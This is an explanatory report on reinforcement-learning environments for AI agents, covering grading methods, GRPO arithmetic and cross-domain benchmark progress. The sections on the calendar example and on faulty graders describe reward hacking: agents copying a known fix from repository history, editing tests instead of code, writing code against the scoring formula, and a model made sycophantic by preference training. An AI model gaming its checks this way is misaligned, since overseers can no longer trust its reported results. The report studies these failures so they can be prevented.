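# Why AI agents improve faster in domains that have reinforcement-learning environments

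## What a training environment is, and the claim to be tested

A reinforcement-learning environment is software, or occasionally a physical setup, in which an AI model can practice a kind of work and receive a score for each attempt. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these environments to train agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. A programming agent, for instance, opens files, edits them, runs the program and reads the error messages.

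AI agents have improved much more at programming and mathematics than at most other work. A common explanation is that a computer can run and check code in seconds, so developers can give a model huge amounts of scored practice at programming. They can't do the same as easily for a lawsuit or a course of medical treatment. If this explanation is right, companies could speed up progress in a lagging domain by building environments for it, and a good deal of investment now depends on that idea. But there are several other explanations, and some are hard to distinguish from this one.

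### One bug fix, step by step

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. Suppose a calendar program gives February 28 days in every year. Its repository, the folder that holds the source files and their change history, includes a test that checks for 29 days in February 2028, and the test fails. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build environments for a January 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Their first example of an environment is a repository with failing tests.

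The environment here is the repository, an operating system and the commands the agent may use. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) defines an environment as a triple ⟨S, A, P⟩, where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the calendar case, a state is roughly the current contents of every file, an action is a command such as "run the tests", and P describes how the computer responds.

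A task in that world consists of an instruction ("make all the tests pass"), a starting state (the repository before the bug fix) and a grader, which scores the attempt. Luo and colleagues' formal version also includes a stopping condition and a discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. The calendar task's grader is a short script that runs the test suite after the agent stops. It returns 1 if the leap-year test now passes and every test that passed before still does, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward because a program can compute it by checking the result, without human judgment.

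A rollout is one complete attempt. The agent might list the files, find the function, add a rule that every fourth year is a leap year, run the tests, discover that a test for 1900 now fails (1900 was not a leap year), correct the rule and stop. The developer runs many rollouts from the same starting state, say 64, and they differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Suppose 16 succeed, a pass rate of 25%. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes next, so that the choices in the 16 successful rollouts become more likely and the choices in the other 48 less likely. The developer repeats this over many tasks without ever showing the model the correct repair.

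Training relies on differences between attempts. If all 64 rollouts pass, or all 64 fail, the algorithm has no better strategy to favor and the model learns nothing from them. Training relies just as heavily on the grader. Suppose the calendar repository still contains its later history, including the saved change in which a human engineer fixed the bug. The agent can copy that change and score 1, a trick Barber and Denain's interviewees describe. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what the task's author intended. The interviewees ranked resistance to it above every other quality they look for.

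People in the industry use "environment" and "task" loosely, so counts of environments from different companies may not be comparable. Barber and Denain note that one clone of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one. Most mathematics problems need only a question and an answer key, with no environment. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, put the reward inside the environment, while Luo and colleagues assign it to the task. Keeping the grader separate from the environment is useful because a domain can lack either a place to practice or a way to score the practice, and these shortages call for different remedies.

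### Learning from text and from recordings

A model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a vast, fixed collection of text, much of it from the web. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classifies pretraining as imitation. Pretraining is how the model would know what a leap year is and how programmers usually write a date function.

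Supervised fine-tuning is also imitation, but of chosen examples. A developer could record an engineer fixing the calendar bug and train the model to reproduce the session. This requires a good solution to copy, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognize one. Barber and Denain point out that a single good recording is enough for fine-tuning, so it suits work where good examples are easy to produce but reliable graders are not. Li and colleagues add that a fixed collection of examples has a fixed difficulty. The examples may be too hard for the model at first, and they teach it little once it has outgrown them. An environment can supply harder tasks as the model improves.

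Reinforcement learning on language models also predates agents. In the older version described by Zhang and colleagues, the model receives one prompt, writes one response and receives one score, and then the episode ends. An agent takes many actions, sees only part of the state at a time, and may receive its only score at the end. In the calendar case, that final 1 or 0 is the only signal the model has for learning about every command it issued.

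Developers mix these methods, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. They save successful rollouts as recordings for fine-tuning, and they train models on the outputs of stronger ones. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a November 2026 article on the trade in training data, points out that a lab that copies another model's slide decks benefits indirectly from the environments that helped produce them. The article gives conflicting evidence on which method contributes more: Mistral Large 4 owed its major gains to reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from fine-tuning. So a model can be good at something because of an environment it never trained in, and outsiders will have trouble telling when this has happened.

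### From competition problems to fictional companies

Reinforcement learning had its early successes in board games, video games and simulated robots. Its use for reasoning in language models more or less began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Barber and Denain describe o1 as trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with the company's earlier GPT-4o. On AIME, an American competition exam for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o scored at the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 at the 89th. Accuracy on AIME also rose smoothly as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning.

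The gains were uneven even then. On a set of hard science questions, o1 raised the physics score from 59.5% to 92.8%, but the biology score only from 61.6% to 69.2%. If Barber and Denain are right about the training mix, the physics gain looks like transfer (improvement on tasks or domains outside the training set), perhaps because physics questions rely on calculation. Transfer would then have helped biology much less.

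Developers moved on to clones of websites and office software. Barber and Denain list copies of the Bloomberg financial terminal, of Airbnb, where the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates, and of Excel, where it must build a pivot table. By early 2026 their interviewees expected the fastest growth in company workflows such as expense reports and customer records.

The latest environments imitate whole workplaces. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports on a San Francisco startup that builds simulated jobs for agents. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, a December 2026 summary of an article in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer invented by the data company Turing. The fictional company has financial records, performance reviews, internal emails and office gossip. Former lawyers, bankers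 and consultants write scenarios for such environments. One scenario is a wrongful-death suit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 fictional documents.

This sequence fits the idea that developers started where grading was easiest, but it also fits other explanations, such as developers choosing the work they considered valuable. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that labs go for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and programming is both.

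### A ladder of grading methods

Comparing how easy domains are to grade requires a scale. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one with five levels. The everyday examples in the last column are not from the paper.

| Rung | Grading method | Domains that Tan and colleagues place there | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executable test or exact match | Software, terminal commands, science questions with one definite answer | A finished sudoku, which anyone can check against the rules |
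| 2 | Simulation | Fluid and structural design, circuits | A bookshelf design, for which a program computes how far the shelf will sag |
| 3 | Reproduction of a reported result | Replication of machine-learning research, computational biology | A newspaper's figure for average local rent, which a reader recomputes from the same listings |
| 4 | Experiment with an instrument | Laboratory chemistry, materials synthesis | A plan to make garden soil less acidic, which someone must carry out and then check with a pH meter |
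| 5 | Expert rubric without ground truth | Law, policy, historical writing | A school essay, which a teacher marks against a list of criteria |

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by an expert, that a person or model uses to score an attempt. "Without ground truth" means that there is no independent fact to check the score against.

Tan and colleagues assign a domain's rung using a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) of the work people do in it, rather than an exam about it. Multiple-choice questions on engineering would be on rung 1, but engineering design is on rung 2 because engineers design things and check them by simulation. Materials science is on rung 4 because scientists have to make the material, even though a program can calculate whether it should be stable. The rung describes a domain's typical work, so some tasks in the domain don't fit it. Law includes some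 narrow classification tasks with an answer key. Software, at the other end of the ladder, has qualities that tests miss. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that many solutions pass the tests but only some are well designed.

The rungs of the ladder also differ in more than one way. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the source of the sudoku example, lists five properties that make a task good for training: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked instead of just marked right or wrong. An experiment with an instrument can do well on agreement but badly on speed. Wei's example of a slow check is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. A rubric applied by a language model is nearly the opposite, because the scoring is fast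 but experts may dispute the result. Moving from rung 4 to rung 5 therefore replaces one difficulty with another, and may not always make training harder.

### The claim, weak and strong

Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" is hard to take literally because, as Tan and colleagues observe, nobody has published a measurement of how much of each domain's work a machine can check. Wei also slightly overstates the link between verification and environments by treating the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an environment. ChinaTalk describes vendors who build a working copy of PowerPoint and then hire management consultants and designers to write the rubric. A model can practice in that environment even though grading its work depends on expert judgment.

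In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Karpathy similarly argues that a model can practice a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt rewarded by an automated process. Skill at other tasks has to come from generalization or from weaker means such as imitation. Karpathy holds that this difference drives the "jagged" frontier, in which models excel at some tasks and stumble at others that people find no harder.

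The claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that agents improve faster at the work an environment represents than they would have without it. The strong version is that other domains lag mainly because they lack environments, so building them would close most of the gap. The weak version could be true without the strong one. For example, a realistic hospital simulator might well make agents better at clinical decisions, but they might still trail far behind programming agents because they misread scans.

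The rival explanations are these:

- The web holds far more code and worked mathematics than records of, say, how an accounts department closes its books, so pretraining may have put programming ahead before reinforcement learning began.
- Models may see too poorly to handle screens, medical images and laboratory equipment well, however much practice they get.
- Much professional work depends on workplace context, such as private files, unwritten rules and what a colleague agreed to last month, and an agent without that context will fail even if it has the skill.
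- Developers may have put more effort of every kind into programming because it sells.
- The people who build AI models are mostly programmers themselves, so they can write tasks, notice mistakes and judge results in software without hiring outside experts.

Karpathy concedes some of this. *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, jc-aiwiki's notes on an April 2026 talk, reports that he named two complications: what labs decide is worth getting good at, and the tendency to build more environments where they are useful. The notes give chess as an example of lab choice, since GPT-4 reportedly played much better than GPT-3.5 because OpenAI added chess data to pretraining. Commercial priority is hard to treat as a rival explanation, because part of its effect comes from paying for environments. It counts against the strong claim only to the extent that it improves agents in other ways, such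 as through better data or more staff.

Causation may also run the other way. A model learns nothing from a task if every rollout fails, so developers have reason to build environments for work that models can already sometimes do. Some of the association between environments and fast progress would therefore appear even if the environments contributed little.

Comparisons across benchmarks can show whether progress follows the ladder, but even if it does, any of the rival explanations could still be true. Before-and-after records hold the domain fixed, although developers changed many other things in the same months. The best records of this kind come from software engineering and the operation of ordinary computer programs. Training experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can train one model in a set of environments and compare it with a copy that wasn't trained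 in them. They can also test how far the improvement transfers. Interviews and prices are evidence of what builders find scarce. Reports from business operations, medicine and science bear most directly on the strong claim. The best support for that claim would be a case in which someone built good environments for a lagging domain and the lag then shrank.

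## Theory: why cheap and reliable grading matters

The best-documented algorithm for training on scored attempts is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it helps explain why some domains cost so much more to train on than others. The biggest labs may well use something else; Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, expect them to stay with in-house variants of PPO, an older algorithm. But any method that learns from scored attempts has most of the same difficulties.

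### Why a model needs both passes and failures

GRPO collects a group of N rollouts from one starting state and computes an advantage for each, which measures how the rollout did against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the group's mean reward, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean. Training makes a rollout's choices more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

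In the calendar example, 16 of 64 rollouts passed, so μ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When all the rollouts in a group pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that group. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with pass/fail rewards, the update equals σ times the contrast between the average successful rollout and the average failed one. For a given contrast, the update is therefore largest when half the rollouts pass.

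So it matters how often a group contains both passes and failures. If the pass rate is p, all N rollouts pass with probability p^N and all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the group is mixed with probability 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

| Pass rate | Mixed groups, N = 8 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

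Environment builders use similar thresholds. Several of those Barber and Denain interviewed want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One founder also avoids a pass rate of zero because the task may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The formula doesn't explain this, because a group of 64 rollouts at 70% almost always contains both successes and failures, and its σ is still near the maximum. Presumably the model has less left to gain from the task.

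Unanimous groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a record of how often a small Llama model had solved it in 64 tries. With groups of 8, 44% of the problems would give no update, and with groups of 64, 17%. They count 11% as giving no update at any group size, because the model solved them either never or always. That figure is slightly too high, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1% goes unsolved in 64 tries about half the time. In their simulated training run, the share of problems that gave no update rose as the model mastered more of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, also warns about this trend. A fixed set of tasks therefore gets used up, and someone has to keep writing harder ones.

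A toy experiment in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows how learning with GRPO depends on the starting pass rate. An agent had to enter a short passcode of colors. When the code was green-blue-red, the untrained model already succeeded 60% of the time, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 rollouts contained no successes, and the model never improved. GRPO keeps no record of failed combinations, so it could not eliminate them one by one as a person would.

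Developers have ways out of this dead zone. One, described in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), is to start the model partway through a known solution, so that it has less left to do and sometimes finishes. The paper reports that this makes a substantial share of the unsolved problems learnable, though it requires a known solution. Hints can also change which correct answers training favors. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) gives the example of two correct answers that a model finds 1% and 4% of the time without hints, and 10% and 2% of the time with them. The model succeeds more often with hints, but unless the developer corrects for them, training treats the first answer as 20 times as rewarding as the second.

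A mixed group does not guarantee progress. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 hard problems through five training runs. Every problem produced some usable updates, and 35 produced at least as many as the average learnable problem, yet the model improved slowly on them.

This complicates the claim that environments explain fast progress. An environment helps little until the model sometimes succeeds in it, and that initial skill usually comes from pretraining or imitation. The huge supply of code on the web and the supply of coding environments are therefore complementary explanations for progress in coding as much as competing ones. A domain could have an excellent simulator and still see no progress because nobody had written down how the work is done.

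### Price and delay

A low pass rate multiplies the cost of grading. With groups of 64, a developer needs about 88 rollouts on average to get one usable group, meaning one with both passes and failures, at a 2% pass rate, and about 1,030 at 0.1%. Suppose each rollout costs five cents to run and grade. A usable group then costs about $4 at the higher pass rate and $52 at the lower one. If a specialist has to read each result at $50 a time, those costs rise to about $4,400 and $52,000, and a training run needs many such groups. A physical experiment can easily cost more than the specialist. Developers in every domain also have to pay for the computing power to run the rollouts.

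Training on a small set of tasks can still take many attempts. Patel and AJ point out that one stage in the training of Alibaba's Qwen-3 used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. But the questions had to be as hard as possible while staying within the model's ability, and finding such questions takes many trial runs.

Delay in grading is a separate problem from cost. Looking up whether a customer renewed a subscription costs almost nothing, but the company has to wait a year to find out. All the rollouts in a group can wait for their scores at the same time, but updates have to happen in sequence because each one starts from the model that the last one produced. A thousand updates take about three and a half days if each requires a five-minute wait, and about 83 years if each requires a one-month wait.

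Training on old attempts while waiting for new grades is riskier for language models than for game-playing systems, which learned well from old recordings. Even moderately outdated rollouts can make a language model's training stall or collapse, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose explanations are openly speculative. The same post also reports strong gains from as few as ten updates. With a one-month wait for each, ten updates take ten months, which is slow but possible. Long delays therefore probably limit how much a model can learn this way rather than prevent it from learning at all.

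Uneven delays can also bias the result. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained an agent to build predictive models, some of which run in under a second while others take much longer. If an agent chooses a one-minute method and a ten-minute method equally often, the fast one produces ten times as many finished attempts per hour, and so ten times as much training signal. On a text-classification task, the agent settled on a very fast method that scored 0.64, although a slower one scored 0.65. The loss was small, but it was due entirely to the difference in running time. Yang and colleagues corrected the bias by weighting each attempt in proportion to its duration.

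### One score for many steps

GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to everything the model wrote in it. If the calendar agent opens three irrelevant files and then repairs the function, training reinforces opening those files as well as the repair. Working out which actions led to the score is called the credit assignment problem. Over enough rollouts, the effect on useless actions should cancel out because they also appear in failures, but longer tasks need more rollouts for this to happen.

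Long tasks also have lower pass rates. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. Lengthening the task moves the pass rate from comfortably above the builders' minimum to below it, even though the agent is just as good at each step.

One answer is partial credit. Yang and colleagues had a second model insert progress messages into the agent's program, such as one reporting that the data had loaded, and awarded 0.1 for each message that appeared when the program ran. Partial credit gives the agent more to exploit, so they kept the second model frozen during training and gave working programs their real score instead of partial credit. In many domains, nobody can say what the intermediate milestones are. For example, a lawyer might concede a minor point to win a larger one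 later, and would probably lose credit for the concession if graded by a checklist.

Resettable environments make it easier to find where an agent goes wrong. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) compared two agents doing simulated household chores, one trained by imitation and one that had gone through reinforcement learning. The second got to within two actions of success about six times as often. Liu and Qian then saved those near-complete states and let both agents continue from identical copies, and the second agent was also better at finishing. They could not have given both agents exactly the same starting point in a real kitchen.

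### When the grader is wrong

Suppose an agent succeeds at a hard task 0.5% of the time, and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of failures. Of 10,000 rollouts, 50 are real successes and 9,950 are failures, of which the grader accepts 199. Four out of five rewarded rollouts are then wrong. The measured pass rate is about 2.5%, which looks normal because it is in the range environment builders aim for.

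GRPO magnifies the effect of false passes when passes are rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that each accepted rollout gets a weight equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. A single pass among 64 rollouts therefore gets a weight of √63, or nearly 8, even if the grader accepted it by mistake.

How much harm this does depends on why the grader errs. If it accepts failures at random, at a rate e, the expected reward is p + (1 − p)e, which still rises with the true pass rate p. Random mistakes therefore slow training, but it still favors real solutions. If the 199 false passes share a trick, however, the agent can raise its score by using the trick more often. If training increased the trick and the real solutions in proportion, the agent would end up with a perfect score but produce real solutions only a fifth of the time. Tricks tend to be easier than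 the work, so the real share could well be lower.

In the standard case of reward hacking in programming, the one from the calendar example, the agent copies the engineer's later repair from the repository's history. The tests pass because the code now works, but training reinforces the habit of looking up the answer in the history, which is useless for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Deleting the later commits (saved changes) prevents this, but an agent with internet access may find the same repair online. A founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against such tricks takes "many many iterations".

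Other cases involve a poor measure of success. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block upside down. They also report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of the code. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to build a model that picks out the phrase carrying a tweet's sentiment. The agent used no machine learning and instead wrote out the scoring formula and searched the tweet for a phrase that would score well.

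In software, a developer who spots such a trick can fix the environment and rerun everything the same day. In other domains, the error may be in people's preferences. According to Patel and AJ, OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because the company had trained it on user preferences, and no test suite exists for flattery. Similarly, an expert's rubric may reward a legal memo for sounding confident.

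Reliable grading and cheap grading don't always go together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks formal proof checkers as the most trustworthy kind of check, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgment and model opinion at the bottom. Physical experiments rank much lower on Tan and colleagues' ladder, only one rung above expert rubrics.

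### Starting over, and starting many at once

The comparison within a group is fair only if every rollout begins in the same state. If a sales agent practices on 64 real customers, some will be more willing to buy than others, so a good score may reflect the customer more than the pitch. PPO partly corrects for this by training a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward from each situation, and comparing the actual reward with the prediction. But the critic needs its own data, and its errors add more noise. A simulator can reset the same customer to the start of the conversation before each of the 64 pitches.

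Running attempts in parallel saves time. Sixty-four one-hour attempts take an hour on 64 copies of a program, but more than two and a half days on a single machine in a laboratory. Failed attempts in real settings also have lasting consequences. If an agent deletes the accounts in a copied database, its developer can restart with a new copy, but nobody would let the agent practice on the original.

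### The case for verifiability

Wei and Karpathy argue more generally, but most of their conditions follow from this arithmetic. Wei's conditions include fast checks that can run in parallel, which reduce delay, and low noise, which means low grader error. He also includes continuous reward, which allows comparisons within a group of attempts even when none fully succeeds. Karpathy requires that a model be able to start a new attempt, which makes group comparisons possible. Wei's basic argument is that these properties let a developer take many training steps with a lot of signal in each. He also attributes digital work's lead over physical work to faster iteration.

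Karpathy thinks we can predict which jobs AI will take over by asking whether somebody can check the result. For computers in the 1980s, he says, the question would have been whether somebody could write out the procedure.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work beforehand. With an answer key, a program can instantly grade a hard competition problem, and a thorough set of tests does the same for code. Verifiability therefore depends partly on the work of a domain's builders, so lagging domains can improve theirs. But this is harder in some domains than in others. Wei's examples include essays that take longer to fact-check than to write.

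His evidence for the law is weaker than the reasoning behind it. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. He also says a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks are weak evidence of whether hard-to-verify work would have improved more slowly.

### How much a model can learn from one score

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information than pretraining does, which makes its success in any domain look surprising. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token, a word or piece of a word, at every position. Each token supplies at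 most 16 bits, and about 3 late in training. In reinforcement learning, a pass/fail score supplies at most 1 bit for an entire rollout, which may run to 10,000 tokens, or a million for long agent tasks. Ord estimates that the model therefore receives 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than in pretraining for the same amount of computing.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*) adds that most scores carry far less than one bit. In *bits per sample* he uses the standard formula for the information in a yes-or-no outcome:

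H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.14 bits at 2% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. He also argues that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computing. Getting from one success in 100,000 to one in 100 would then take three such rises, and scores would provide almost no information during any of them.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that ten updates can make a visible difference because the bits from a score are all about whether a task succeeds, while pretraining's bits are about predicting every word, and most words have little to do with success. Its best evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it supplies far more bits. Ord and Dwarkesh Patel both grant that bits can differ in value, and Ord stresses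 that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will improve, but a better guide to where improvement will take little compute, which is on short tasks that the model already gets right a fair part of the time.

Attempts to measure the returns directly have been inconclusive. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that computing for reinforcement learning must increase about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in computing at the time of answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. It also cites an experiment in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope of the scaling curve, and suggests that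 better and more varied environments have probably improved returns since then. If so, the computing needed for progress in a domain depends partly on how good its environments are, not only on whether they exist.

### The missing quantity

None of these formulas includes transfer to other tasks. The GRPO update moves the model toward what its successful attempts had in common and away from what its failures did. In the calendar task, the successful attempts might share a fact about leap years or a habit of rerunning the tests before stopping. Both earn the same reward, but the habit might also help with work unrelated to calendars, such as preparing a tax return.

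Theory doesn't settle whether skills learned through reinforcement learning in one domain carry over to others. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces depth without breadth, and recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing agents usually got worse at learning one Atari game after training on another. Dwarkesh Patel worries that a general strategy of stepping back and thinking is too rare in a model's attempts for training to pick it out, so the model learns a narrow shortcut first. But those early agents knew only their games, while a language model starts with some knowledge of tax returns and may be able to apply a habit it learned from programming to them. If such habits carry over widely, programming environments could improve agents in lagging domains too; otherwise, each domain needs its own environments. The only way to find out is to train a model in one domain and test it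 in another.

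## Comparisons of progress across domains

If programming agents improved so quickly because their work is cheap to grade, progress should generally be fastest in domains where a program can check the work and slowest where only an expert can. Benchmark results fit this prediction fairly well for how good agents are, but much less well for how fast they improve.

### Scores in five kinds of work

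The largest comparison, *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer et al., 2026), mostly reuses results that other researchers had already released. It combines records from 30 benchmarks, covering 745 agents and 11,891 tasks, and sorts the benchmarks into five groups. To measure the frontier in a given quarter, it takes the best success rate on each task among all agents whose models had been released by then. It averages these rates over the tasks in a benchmark, then over the benchmarks in a group.

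| Kind of work | Benchmarks | Usual graders | Frontier score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs) | 2 | Exact match | 0.97 |
| Programming | 8 | Test scripts | 0.80 |
| Graphical interfaces (desktop programs and websites) | 4 | Scripts, models and people | 0.71 |
| Research and reasoning | 9 | Mostly scripts and answer keys | 0.68 |
| Enterprise workflows (law, clinical records, customer support and other office work) | 7 | Scripts and models | 0.57 |

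Programming gained the most of any group between 2024 and 2026, rising 0.63 from an implied starting score of about 0.17. The top and bottom of the table fit the ladder, but the middle fits less well because research and reasoning trails graphical interfaces even though its graders are mostly automatic. The research and reasoning group is also an odd mixture of competition mathematics, replications of astrophysics papers, and software tasks that could as easily count as programming.

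The enterprise score is low partly because of strict scoring. In HarveyAI-Lab, one of the seven enterprise benchmarks, a model judges each piece of legal work on between 23 and 194 criteria, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. Five models tried each of the 1,000 tasks once, and only 0.17% of attempts succeeded, although the average attempt met about 29% of its criteria. This near-zero success rate lowers the group's average. Without HarveyAI-Lab, the enterprise score would be about 0.66, nearly level with research and reasoning.

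Keeping the best result from any agent also favors popular benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, has results from 192 agents, while no enterprise benchmark has more than 18. If every agent had an independent 10% chance of solving a task, at least one of five agents would solve it 41% of the time, and at least one of 192 would almost always do so. Real agents tend to fail on the same tasks, so the effect is smaller, but it still inflates the programming score relative to the enterprise score. Three of the enterprise benchmarks also include only models released by late 2025. Krsteski and colleagues warn against treating their frontier as a measure of progress across the whole field.

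The size of programming's gain is also hard to interpret, because function calling had little room left to improve. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem within software tasks, where recent progress seemed to have shifted toward the hardest ones. It used the Rasch model, a standard tool for analyzing exams, in which the log odds of success equal the test-taker's ability minus the task's difficulty. A single ability that rose over time reproduced most of the apparent shift, because success rates on the easy tasks were already near their maximum. The same arithmetic applies between domains. An increase in ability that raises the success rate on one task from 17% to 80% raises it on another from 80% to only 99%, so the same improvement can appear as a gain of 63 points in one domain and 19 in another.

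Automatic grading alone also can't explain the large differences within programming. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. Agents have nearly saturated competition-style programming and are improving quickly at fixing bugs in real repositories, but they still do poorly at making existing software run faster, even though a computer can time a program as easily as it can run a test. Perhaps large speed-ups are so rare in a model's early attempts that training has few successes to reinforce.

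Shi and colleagues also found that a single factor explains most of the variation in scores, so a model that does better on one benchmark usually does better on most others. This counts against the idea that each domain advances through its own environments, which should produce specialized models. But the eight models ranged from OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and such large differences in overall ability would hide any specialization. With a wider selection of models, Krsteski and colleagues found that the main factor explained 55% of the variation across their five groups and only 25% to 34% across individual benchmarks, so domain-specific skill could explain much of the rest. Both results are also consistent with every developer neglecting the same domains.

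### How far behind, and how fast

A score depends on how hard a benchmark's tasks are, so 0.80 in programming and 0.57 in office work aren't on a common scale. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, uses human working time instead. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the agent completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve:

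p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β measures how strongly the task's length affects that chance. Each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. At METR's typical β of 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon finishes a four-hour task about 23% of the time.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this method to nine benchmarks in July 2025. The models it tested are now old, but it is still useful because it separates an agent's level in a domain from its rate of improvement. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. In computer use, where an agent operates websites or desktop programs as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but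 doubled about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, whose data the study treated separately, took about 20 months to double.

Computer use seemed to follow the same path as programming, two years behind. This counts against a simple form of the environment claim, in which more environments mean faster progress. According to Barber and Denain, developers trained on mathematics and code first and moved on to clones of websites and office software later, so under that claim programming should have been pulling away from computer use.

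The claim could still be true. Both kinds of agent are built on the same language models, so a better model could raise both horizons even if much of its improvement came from programming practice. Computer use also isn't hard to grade, since a script can inspect the files and settings an agent leaves behind. The result is therefore less of a problem for Wei's verifier's law than for the idea that the number of environments determines how fast agents improve. The slow progress in driving seems to fit the law, because a car can't restart a failed trip 64 times from the same junction.

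The data are also weak where they matter for this comparison. METR had no task-by-task results for its desktop benchmark, OSWorld, so it relied on overall scores. For Tesla, it used the distance driven between driver takeovers, as reported by the drivers themselves and by tracking apps, and converted it to time using assumed speeds. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the driving figure may represent Tesla better than self-driving cars in general. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its software tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which makes the comparison hard to repeat with current models.

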